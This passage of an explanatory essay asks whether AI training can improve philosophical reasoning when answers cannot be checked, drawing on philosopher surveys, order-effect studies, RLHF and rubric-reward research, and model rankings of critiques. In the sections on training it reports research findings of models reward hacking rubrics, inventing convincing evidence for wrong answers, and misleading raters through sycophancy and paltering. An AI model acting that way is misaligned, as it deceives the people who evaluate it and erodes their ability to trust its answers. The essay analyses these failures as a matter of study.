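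The population question shows how the exchange might go. Someone argues that the trillion people at a welfare of 2 are better because their total welfare is greater (X). A critic objects that, by the same reasoning, enough people with barely tolerable lives would be better than any flourishing civilisation (X₁). The defender replies that people cannot imagine such large numbers, so their intuitions about them are worthless (X₂). The critic then compares one person at 100 with fifty-one people at 2, which anyone can imagine, and still prefers the one person (X₃). Philosophy has no rules for deciding when such an exchange is over, as chess does for a game.

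The participant who had proposed the rule was not convinced. They argued that someone who knows a move is best only because they tried all the others has learned nothing that applies to other positions. Likewise, they said, if philosophers are still arguing over a question, they have not produced anything that people or AI systems should build on. The participant challenged others to name any useful knowledge that is not far easier to check than to acquire.

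Chess endings may be an example of knowledge that people can't easily check. Computers have solved every ending with seven or fewer pieces by exhaustive search, and some of the wins take hundreds of moves that no grandmaster can explain. Players use these results, but anyone who doubts one has to repeat much of the search or trust the program. The rest of the reply does little to help someone training an AI system, because if a philosophical result counts as knowledge only once people can easily check it, trainers still have no way to mark answers to open questions.

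The comparison with chess has a weakness too, because the proofs about difficulty concern the worst case. Strong players judge most positions well without examining anything like 810,000 sequences. They learned to do this from wins and losses in thousands of games. Philosophers have also had long practice, but no such results to learn from, so it is unclear how good their judgement has become.

### How far philosophers agree

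*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the best data on philosophers' opinions. In October and November 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers around the world, nearly all of them working or publishing in English, to answer at least 50 multiple-choice questions from a list of 100. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. The table shows the percentage who accepted or leaned toward each of the two most popular answers to some of the questions.

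| Question | Most popular answer | Second most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Is abortion in the first trimester permissible? | Yes, 81.7% | No, 13.1% |
| Does God exist? | No, 66.9% | Yes, 18.9% |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes, 62.1% | No, 26.1% |
| What should one do in Newcomb's problem? | Take both boxes, 39.0% | Take one box, 31.2% |
| Is beauty objective or subjective? | Objective, 43.5% | Subjective, 40.6% |
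| Which ethical theory is right? | Virtue ethics, 37.0% | Deontology, 32.1% |

Consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, came third among ethical theories, chosen by 30.6% of respondents. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and the rest were undecided or gave some other response.

Of these philosophers, 39% favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% favour taking one, so if the problem has a right answer, at least 31% of them are wrong. If a developer paid a randomly chosen philosopher to label answers to the problem, the labels would therefore depend heavily on who was chosen.

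Agreement among philosophers is also not necessarily a sign that they are right. Bourget and Chalmers point out that a survey of philosophers' views would be some guide to the truth if philosophers tended to converge on it. They don't claim this for their own survey, because it is "not clear" that philosophers do converge. Their results also give little sign that philosophers are argued out of their positions. Among people who took part in both 2009 and 2020, the balance of opinion on most questions moved by less than two percentage points. This figure somewhat understates how often people changed their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

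The survey is weaker evidence about philosophers' ability to judge arguments. Two philosophers might agree that the case for taking one box is ingenious and the case for taking both is solid, yet weigh them differently. About 70% of those who answered a question on rational disagreement thought two people with the same evidence could rationally disagree. If they are right, a split in the survey need not mean that anyone has misjudged an argument. Inconsistent judgements by the same philosopher would be more direct evidence of bad judgement.

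### Verdicts that depend on the order of the cases

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman looked for such evidence in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order influenced the judgements of all three groups, and the philosophers were affected about as much as the others.

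Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to eliminate the effect. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person read two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. The other case was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1, extremely good, to 7, extremely bad.

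Of the people who read Switch before Push, 24% rated the two actions the same, compared with 45% of those who read Push first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop did. The main reason is that ratings of Switch changed with the order, averaging 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. People who had just condemned one killing seemed to feel obliged to judge the next one the same way.

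Philosophers were no less susceptible than the other academics, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference. The researchers told half the participants to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, did no better. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift is larger than among the other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 ethicists, so the difference may be due to chance.

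The wording of a case had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. They can choose a programme that saves 200 people for certain, or one that has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read options that described how many people would be saved, and others read options that described how many would die. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described lives saved, and 79% when they described deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

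The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such answers may be rational. If people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", the safe option really is more attractive in that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second scenario each person read. Instead, people's second answers moved toward those usually given under the opposite wording, which they had seen first.

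These results nearly meet the definition of a hard-to-supervise task. The order of two cases does not change what happens in either of them, so some of the ratings must be mistaken, and the mistakes lean in a predictable direction. A developer collecting labels could shuffle the cases so that the biases partly cancelled out, but the result would be an average of conflicting verdicts, and there is no particular reason to think the average is correct. "Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments", a guest post on the philosophy news site *Daily Nous*, reports that later work has confirmed the order effects.

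The evidence is less clear for general principles. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Endorsement was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 66 philosophers in the later study took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the first result was a fluke.

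Neither experiment asked anyone to assess an argument. Participants typically spent less than a minute on a case, or a minute or two if told to reflect, while a philosopher reviewing a paper may spend days on it and read others' objections to it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite a 1991 study in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn found philosophy graduate students much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than her comparison groups, which included schoolteachers. Philosophers may therefore be good at judging reasoning but no better than anyone else at judging cases. That would still be a problem for ethics, where arguments often use verdicts about cases as premises.

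### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

If people judge arguments better than conclusions, developers could reward good arguments without rewarding particular conclusions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collecting and rating several hundred critiques of philosophical and other positions. They hold that judging an argument is less contentious than judging a conclusion, and easier still when the argument appears alongside the claims and replies others have already made.

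Their example is a conversation about utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Alice proposes the theory, and Bob can object in two ways. He can appeal to intuition, using a case such as Push, in which many people think it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Or he can appeal to infinity. If the universe contains infinitely many happy people, its total welfare is already infinite, and making one more person happy does not increase it. Utilitarianism then seems unable to explain why anyone should make another person happy.

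People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on much about these objections. Both are sensible if Alice has not mentioned them. If she said at the start that she was only considering finite populations, the objection from infinity is almost irrelevant. If she has already explained why she distrusts intuitions about cases like Push, Bob adds little by just repeating the intuition. Cooper and colleagues add that the objection from intuition challenges something more central to the theory, but the objection from infinity is easier to make airtight. They also note that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach the arguments.

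On this reply, people cannot mark the answer to "Is utilitarianism true?", but they don't need to. A developer could penalise a model for raising the problem of infinity against a theory restricted to finite populations, and most philosophers would approve, whatever they thought of the theory. Developers could probably train a lot of philosophical skill this way, including relevance, clarity and attention to what an opponent has actually said.

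Marking is more likely to go wrong when the marker has to decide how much weight to give an argument. A utilitarian and a critic can agree that Push is a relevant case and still disagree about whether it is a minor problem for the theory or a refutation. They disagree because they differ on how far to trust moral intuitions, which is itself a philosophical question, and the marker will have a view on it too. Even fair marks for individual arguments would not show which conclusion to draw. Someone who has given Bob's objections 7 and 4 out of 10, and Alice's replies 6 and 5, still doesn't know whether to be a utilitarian.

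Philosophers sometimes agree more on a conclusion than on the best argument for it. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, nearly 80% accepted or leaned toward the view that there is an external world and that we can know about it. But no more than 23% chose any one of the six listed responses to scepticism about this as the strongest. Picking the strongest of several arguments is harder than telling a good one from a bad one, so this is not a direct counterexample to Cooper and colleagues' claim. It does suggest that their claim holds for some questions and not for others, and that philosophers may disagree as much about fine distinctions between good arguments as about conclusions.

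### Recognising what one could not have written

Bentham's Bulldog defends human judges on different grounds, arguing that people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can produce. The post gives the example of Derek Parfit, a British philosopher known for his work on the population question. Many of his readers can tell that his philosophy is very good, though few could do it at his level.

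One of Parfit's arguments shows why this is plausible. It starts with ten billion people at a welfare level of 100, then adds another ten billion at 50. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the new people have good lives and the original people are unaffected. Moving everyone to 80 then raises the total and removes the inequality, which looks like an improvement. So twenty billion people at 80 seem at least as good as ten billion at 100. Repeating these steps often enough makes an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living seem at least as good as the original one. A reader can follow this argument in a few minutes, see why each step is appealing, and recognize that they must either reject a step or accept the conclusion, even if they could never have invented the argument themselves.

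If people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can produce, philosophers could train systems somewhat better than themselves, and Bentham's Bulldog bases a training proposal on that hope. But Parfit's readers disagree about how to respond to his argument. Some reject the claim that adding people cannot make things worse, some deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, and some accept the conclusion. They recognise that the argument is good but still cannot tell what to conclude from it. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges a similar problem. An ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case rewarding quality would never decide between them. Bentham's Bulldog also allows that, at some higher level, people may no longer be better at recognising good philosophy than at doing it, but would find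 it a little surprising if that advantage ended abruptly.

Parfit is also a favourable example, because his reputation is long established and readers expect to be impressed. We don't hear about excellent philosophers whom nobody recognised. Even largely formal work has sometimes been recognised late. In 1879 Gottlob Frege published the book that most logicians now regard as the beginning of modern logic. John Venn, an eminent logician, reviewed it and judged Frege's system greatly inferior to George Boole's older one. Other logicians came to appreciate Frege over the following decades, but someone who marks a model's answers during training has to judge them within minutes or hours.

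Parfit's readers also had the advantage that he was trying to work out what was true. Training pushes a model toward whatever the people marking its answers approve of, including mistakes they don't notice. People who are good at judging philosophy written in the ordinary way may be considerably worse at judging answers shaped by this training.

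## What training rewards when answers cannot be checked

The argument's third premise is that training improves mainly what its reward measures. Developers compute rewards in several ways, and the simplest needs only an answer key.

In verifiable-reward training, the model might write eight attempts at the earlier example, the integral of x·eˣ from 0 to 1. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random. In three of them it reaches the right answer, 1. In another three it substitutes only the upper limit and gets 0. In the last two it integrates x and eˣ separately, multiplies the results and gets e/2, about 1.36.

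A program compares each final answer with the key and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average reward in this group is 3/8, or 0.375, and subtracting it from each reward gives +0.625 for a right attempt and −0.375 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then makes each word of the three right attempts slightly more probable and each word of the other five slightly less. (Developers often divide these differences by the group's standard deviation first, which changes the size of the adjustment but not its direction.) If all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

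The program checks only the final answer, so an attempt with two mistakes that cancel out earns full credit. This does little harm in the long run, because someone who relies on cancelling mistakes will get the next integral wrong.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the population question. In five it prefers the trillion people at a welfare of 2, and in three the ten billion at 100. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that verifiable-reward training is only useful where there is a truth to verify against. The developer could still enter a personal verdict as the answer key, say for the smaller population. The three attempts that agree would then get +0.625 each, even if the whole argument in one of them is that crowded planets are unpleasant. The other five would get −0.375 each, however well the model argued. The arithmetic is the same as for the integral,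 but a bad argument for the developer's side will never cause the model to be marked wrong on the next question, so training cannot remove it.

### Scores from preferences

Human-feedback training replaces the key with people's choices between pairs of answers. The model that developers fit to these choices, called the reward model, gives each answer a score r. Developers assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer a to answer b depends on the difference between their scores:

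P(a over b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

If two answers have equal scores, the rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. The developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. When they then train the language model on these scores, they usually add a penalty for writing very differently than it did before this training, because the reward model is less reliable on text unlike anything the raters saw.

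On the population question, suppose 60% of raters prefer an essay defending the larger population to an equally well-written one defending the smaller. The reward model will learn to score the first essay about 0.4 points higher, because sigmoid(0.4) is roughly 0.6. This gap accurately predicts what raters will choose, but the language model's training favours the higher score, and the first essay always has it. Unless the penalty prevents it, the model will end up defending the larger population almost always, even though 40% of raters preferred the other essay. If the raters had split 40–60 instead, it would have ended up defending the smaller population almost always.

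The same can happen with a slight preference for essays that agree with the reader. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions that connect preference data to a tilt in the reward and then to a drift in the model's behaviour. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

### The best of a hundred answers

Training on human preferences can still help. How much it helps depends on how large the raters' errors are compared with the real differences in quality. Some invented numbers can illustrate this.

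Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and a judge picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's quality plus a persuasive error, the amount by which the answer seems better or worse than it is. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of s.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The score's standard deviation is √(1 + s²). Quality accounts for a share 1/(1 + s²) of the score's variance and, on average, the same share of the winner's score. The winner's expected quality is therefore 2.51/√(1 + s²).

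| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's expected quality | Winner's expected persuasive error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a perfect judge) | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

Even a poor judge, with an error of 2, chooses an answer 1.1 better than average. But that answer scores about 5.6, so anyone who trusted the score would think the improvement was five times as large as it is. The chosen answer is also unusually misleading, because most of its score comes from persuasiveness that the judge mistook for quality. If proofs are judged as accurately as in the second row and philosophy as in the third, the same amount of selection improves philosophy half as much as proofs, which would be enough to cause a lag.

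Quality can fall only if one of the assumptions fails. For example, errors may have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the usual error is 0.5, but one answer in a thousand also contains a trick that adds 20 points to its score, such as an invented quotation that seems to settle the matter. Among 100 answers there is usually no such trick, and the winner's expected quality is about 2.0. Among 3,000 answers, about three contain the trick, and one of them wins however weak it otherwise is, so the winner's expected quality drops to about 0.8, which is still above average.

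The judge's favourite answer can be worse than average if the persuasive error grows as quality drops. An honest answer to the population question has to include each theory's ugly implication, while a worse answer that leaves these out may seem more decisive. Suppose the persuasive error has a standard deviation of 2 and rises by 1.5 points, on average, for each point of quality lost. Then the judge's favourite among 100 answers has an expected quality of about −0.9, and picking an answer at random would be better.

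Training also favours whatever scores highest, though it does so over a great many attempts rather than by choosing one answer from a hundred. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who trained against a learned reward model and measured the results with a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for the truth. Past a certain point, further training lowered the gold score.

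### Approval without correctness

Because the gold model was a program, that result does not show whether people would be fooled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers so that they could compare approval with correctness. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and students had ten minutes to check it.

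After the model was trained, raters approved of its answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but the answers were barely more accurate. Raters also became worse at catching mistakes. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41% of its answers before and 65% after in one version of the story task, and 30% before and 48% after in the programming task. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers about stories. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters thought of.

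In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this experiment and tried to repeat part of it. They found that the reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The language model saw a shortened version, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they gave both models the full story and switched to a newer model that reasoned step by step, training raised accuracy from 49%, no better than guessing between the two possible answers, to 72%.

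The critics corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people. Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they had withheld the story on purpose to imitate people who have no time to read long documents. But they had not explained this in the original paper, and the critique leaves little reason to treat their figures as typical of human-feedback training.

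The flawed version, in which the reward model could not see the story, may be the better guide to philosophy. When the reward model could check arguments against the story, training made the language model more accurate. The population question has no such story, so a judge can only read the argument and decide whether it is convincing, roughly as the reward model did when the story was withheld. The comparison is imperfect, because a good judge can notice an invalid step in a philosophical argument without consulting anything else. The outcome may also be milder than the original paper suggested. When Chandna and colleagues used the newer model but again withheld the story, accuracy stayed close to guessing and did not get worse.

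In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), human-feedback training increased the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but it also increased misleading language. On a set of marketplace tasks, the trained model produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On a set of political questions, weasel words increased by 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and unverified claims and paltering by about 4% each. The political result is probably more relevant to philosophy, where an essay full of "arguably" and "in some sense" can look careful without making any definite claim.

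### Rubrics and AI judges

Since 2025, many developers have tried to train models on open-ended questions by using rubrics. A rubric is a checklist for one particular question, with a weight for each criterion. A second language model, the AI judge, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. In symbols,

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

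where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that verifiable-reward training is the special case with one criterion, "matches the answer key".

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions using rubrics of 7 to 20 items written by language models. They compared several rewards by testing the trained models on 1,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians.

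| What the AI judge had during training | Test score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer to compare with | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

This is partly encouraging for philosophy, because even a rubric written without a reference answer helped a lot compared with asking the judge for an overall mark. But having a reference answer added another four points, and nobody has one for an open philosophical question. The model that wrote the rubrics also presumably had a good deal of settled medical knowledge to draw on, even without a reference.

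By 2026, several groups had found that models can raise their rubric scores while their answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two causes, one of which is an inaccurate judge. They used three stronger AI models to check criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With a weak judge in medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with a strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%.

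The other cause is the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its answers from before and after training. AI judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by about one point, while factual correctness had fallen by almost one, relevance by more than one and conciseness by nearly three.

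The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should include much more easily than all the ways it can mislead, so a model can score higher by including more. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, and their evidence about quality also comes from AI judges.

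*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training on rubrics can raise a model's rubric score while making its answers worse. It attributes this to weighted sums, which let a model make up for missing the most important point by collecting several easy ones. After rubric training, a small model's score for covering the listed medical points rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physicians' criteria, which assessed whether the answer got the key decision right for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

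Shortening the answers did not fix the problem, and a larger penalty for changing the model helped only when the penalty was large enough to stop the model from learning. Grouping criteria so that an answer earned credit only if it met every criterion in a group, and adding conditions that cancelled the credit, raised the second score to 36.8, still well below where it started. However, the untrained model had scored high partly because it gave cautious answers that left out most of what the rubric asked for.

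Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality decline while the total rubric score rises. To address this, they compared answers with each other on each aspect separately. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. The researchers tested this by having a stronger judge mark the same answers again.

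All of these groups could detect the problem because they could check the training reward against something better, such as the physicians' criteria or a stronger judge. Philosophers could also write separate criteria, and a stronger judge could catch a model misdescribing a theory. But nobody knows which judge to trust about whether one population is better than another, so a model's reasoning about such questions could get worse without anyone noticing.

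### A rubric for the population question

Here is a rubric that a philosopher might write for the population question, with weights invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains correctly why people who judge by total welfare prefer the larger population | 1 |
| Explains correctly why people who judge by average welfare prefer the smaller | 1 |
| Gives a serious objection to each theory | 1 |
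| Defends its own verdict with a valid argument | 2 |

An AI judge could apply the first three criteria fairly reliably. For the third, it might look for the objection that judging populations by average welfare can favour creating people with miserable lives. If everyone alive has a welfare of −10, adding people at −5 raises the average. Training on these criteria would probably make a model better informed and less likely to misrepresent either side.

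A long survey that covers every theory and defends none would score 3 out of 5, while a short answer with an excellent new argument for one verdict, but no survey, would score 2. The philosopher could fix this by making the last criterion compulsory, but "valid" only means that the conclusion follows from the premises, and philosophers who disagree about population ethics mostly disagree about the premises. If the criterion also required plausible premises, the judge would have to decide which of the disputed premises are plausible.

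Suppose the model learns to satisfy the whole rubric. It writes eight answers to a question, four on each side, and all of them score 5 out of 5. Each reward equals the group average, so the training algorithm doesn't change the model. If there is a right conclusion, at least four of the answers miss it, but further training with this rubric can't teach the model which ones.

A rubric also rewards only what its writer thought of. A rubric written before Parfit published his argument about repeatedly adding people and then evening out their welfare would not have included it, so a model that invented the argument would have received no credit for it. A general criterion such as "makes an original and important point" would avoid this, but the judge would then have to recognise importance without help, which is the difficulty the rubric was meant to remove.

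### Bad philosophy in the training text

Besides reward, pretraining text may also contribute to a lag, because it probably contains much more bad philosophy than bad mathematics. Most proofs in textbooks and journals are correct, and when a student posts a wrong solution online, somebody usually points out the error. But people can repeat a confused argument about free will for decades without a correction that everyone accepts. Much bad philosophy also reads like good philosophy, since both use the same vocabulary and cite the same authors.

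Bad reasoning in the training data can't fully explain why models may lag at philosophy, because the internet is also full of broken code and bad medical advice, and models still became good at programming. A model that has read both good and bad reasoning can learn to produce either, and later training influences which it produces. Developers can run tests on code and reward the programs that pass, but they have to rely on raters or rubrics to pick out the better philosophical arguments. A data problem that would be temporary in other fields may therefore persist in philosophy.

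Developers could also remove bad philosophy before pretraining. Some of it would be easy to recognise, such as essays that misstate the theory they attack. To go further, developers would have to judge which of two respectable but incompatible arguments was bad, which is the labelling problem again. It is still a conjecture that the quality of the text makes much difference. A developer could test this by training two models on different selections of philosophical writing, but could compare them only on the aspects of philosophy that people can mark.

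### Plausibility as a target

In an online discussion, someone suggested, perhaps as a joke, that developers could train AI systems to give philosophical answers that sound plausible to humans. Dai thought this was probably a mistake. It would not make a system competent, and it would make the system's competence harder to assess. People judge such answers mainly by how plausible they sound, but if a system has been trained to sound plausible, the plausibility of its answers is weak evidence that they are right.

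Dai gave a further reason for doubt: people who start out confused seem able to arrive at any of several incompatible philosophies, depending on the route they take, and find it highly plausible. His examples were the analytic, continental and non-Western traditions. Training a system for plausibility could therefore lead it to any one of several philosophies.

Another participant replied that there is no real alternative to optimising for plausibility. People do it themselves when they think, keeping the ideas that seem right to them and dropping the rest. On this view, the danger arises when whoever produces the arguments is more capable than whoever judges them. Someone thinking alone is equally skilled at both and so is less likely to be fooled by their own bad arguments, whereas a powerful system might find persuasive errors that no human judge would notice.

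Dai proposed training the system in some other way, having independent grounds to expect it to be competent, and using plausibility only to check for errors. The medical experiments offer some support for the last part. The physicians' criteria revealed the damage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* because the model had not trained on them. Philosophers' judgements might serve the same purpose if developers kept them out of the reward. But developers would have to use this test sparingly, because if they tried fifty training methods and kept the one whose answers the philosophers liked best, they would be selecting for plausibility again, as in the best-of-100 example. Dai's proposal also requires another way to train. The candidates, including training on checkable subjects in the hope of transfer, need to be assessed separately.

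He has also suggested that a model might learn to do good philosophy during pretraining, then stop doing it during human-feedback training as it learns to make arguments look good to users. The medical model was similarly worse at giving patients the key decision after rubric training than before it. If this happens in philosophy, a model may be able to do better under different training than its polished answers suggest.

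### Why writing improved

One objection is that language models have become much better at writing short stories and tactful emails, even though nobody has an answer key for either. If developers could train writing without a key, perhaps they can train philosophy without one too.

Bowkis and colleagues answer that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise, so people's ratings of it are a reliable signal, unlike their ratings of hard-to-supervise tasks. They offer no data for this claim about writing, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides a little. Its researchers trained models for writing with the same kind of rubric that had caused trouble in medicine, and AI judges without a rubric preferred the trained models' work in almost every comparison. The method that made medical answers worse seems to have worked well for prose, at least as judged by other AI models.

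Part of the reason may be that writing aims largely at a response from the reader. A story that readers find gripping is gripping, but an argument about population ethics that they find convincing may still be wrong. Even in writing, raters' responses are an imperfect measure of quality, since a rater may enjoy one flowery paragraph but a reader may not enjoy a hundred.

A good philosophical essay also has to be well written. It should define its terms, put its steps in a sensible order and explain why an objection matters, and people can judge these things about as reliably as they judge other writing. Human-feedback training should therefore improve this side of a model's philosophy, probably faster than it improves the model's choice of premises. Readers used to human philosophers, whose clear prose is often a sign of clear thinking, could easily mistake better writing for better-chosen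 premises.

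## How current models perform on philosophical tasks

Developers have relied heavily on verifiable-reward training in mathematics and code since about 2024, so if the argument is sound, a lag in philosophy should already be visible. Anthropic assumes that it is, and described models as typically worse at tasks with no empirical or mathematical check when it presented a set of tests for reasoning about unverifiable questions. The lag is harder to measure, because testers in philosophy, like trainers, have few known correct answers to check against.

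### Models as judges of arguments

Cooper and colleagues tried to avoid the shortage by rating objections instead of conclusions. Their paper, dated September 2025 and published in July 2026, describes 951 critiques of 442 positions in ethics, the philosophy of mind, decision theory, AI safety, politics and other subjects. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people contributed 1,458 ratings, typically spending 5 to 15 minutes on a short critique.

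Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Centrality is how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of how much of the position the critique refutes. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true. The remaining scales cover clarity, irrelevant material, whether the critique sticks to one issue, and overall quality.

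One position is that we should use approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because voters don't have to think strategically. A critique gives the example of Alice, who likes candidate A, likes B almost as much, and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose, she should vote for A alone, so she does have to think strategically. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave this critique full marks for correctness, 0.5 for centrality, presumably because other arguments also support the position, and 0.67 for strength. The product of these scores is about 0.33, close to her overall rating of 0.35.

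The researchers asked each model for an overall rating of each critique and checked whether it ranked critiques of the same position in the same order as Cooper did. When a model reversed a pair, the penalty was the difference between Cooper's two ratings. Reversing critiques she rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of 0.02, while reversing critiques she rated 0.9 and 0.1 adds 0.8. The ranking error is the average penalty, so a model that matched Cooper's order perfectly would score 0.

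| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

Random ratings reverse about half of the pairs and have an error of 0.173, so reversing every pair would give an error of about 0.35. GPT-5's error is 23% of that, which means it ordered about 77% of the pairs correctly when each pair is weighted by the difference between Cooper's ratings. Guessing would get 50%. The margins of error are around 0.02, too wide to separate models that are close together in the table.

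Newer and larger models mostly did better, and their ranking resembles rankings of general ability. Cooper and colleagues had thought the rankings might differ, because training a model to please users or avoid offence could make it worse at questioning accepted ideas. If such training did any damage, it was too small to cancel the gains from general improvement. This counts against the most pessimistic version of the argument, that philosophical judgement stalls while other skills advance. Judgement could still be improving more slowly than mathematics.

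Models did worse at giving the right absolute rating. Only a few of the leading models had a lower mean squared error than a baseline that gave every critique the dataset's average rating of just over 0.3. This is partly because squared error heavily penalises extreme ratings when they are wrong, which is one reason the researchers preferred to compare rankings.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone can derive a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. One position in the dataset is the following attempt to do so.

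1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise contains an "ought". But the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if she were wrong about Bertie. Someone who thinks nobody has moral duties could therefore accept it without contradiction. Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall.

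A better critique is that the second premise is a moral claim, although it doesn't look like one. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, and some of her beliefs are about what people ought to do, then people ought to do those things. The same experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the failed critique 0.9. Its written reasoning correctly identified the first premise as describing a belief, which was enough to reject the critique, but then concluded that the premise introduced a moral claim through the content of the belief. This was one of the model's largest errors in the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical of how models fail, by reaching a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that changes such as adding worked examples to the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures, so the table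 probably understates what the models can do.

The experts did not disagree about this critique, and its flaw is easy to see once pointed out, so the lack of agreed answers in philosophy can't directly explain the mistake. That lack may contribute indirectly, if developers have given models little practice at this kind of judgement because they can't mark most philosophy automatically.

### Whether the ratings can be trusted

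Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the next most active rater, Caspar Oesterheld, rated 211. A model's ranking error therefore measures its distance from one person's judgement. The researchers used a second measure to find out how far other people differed from her. It is a weighted average of the differences between two sets of ratings, and the overall rating usually counts for half.

| Compared with Cooper's first ratings | The other rater's difference | GPT-5's difference |
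|---|---|---|
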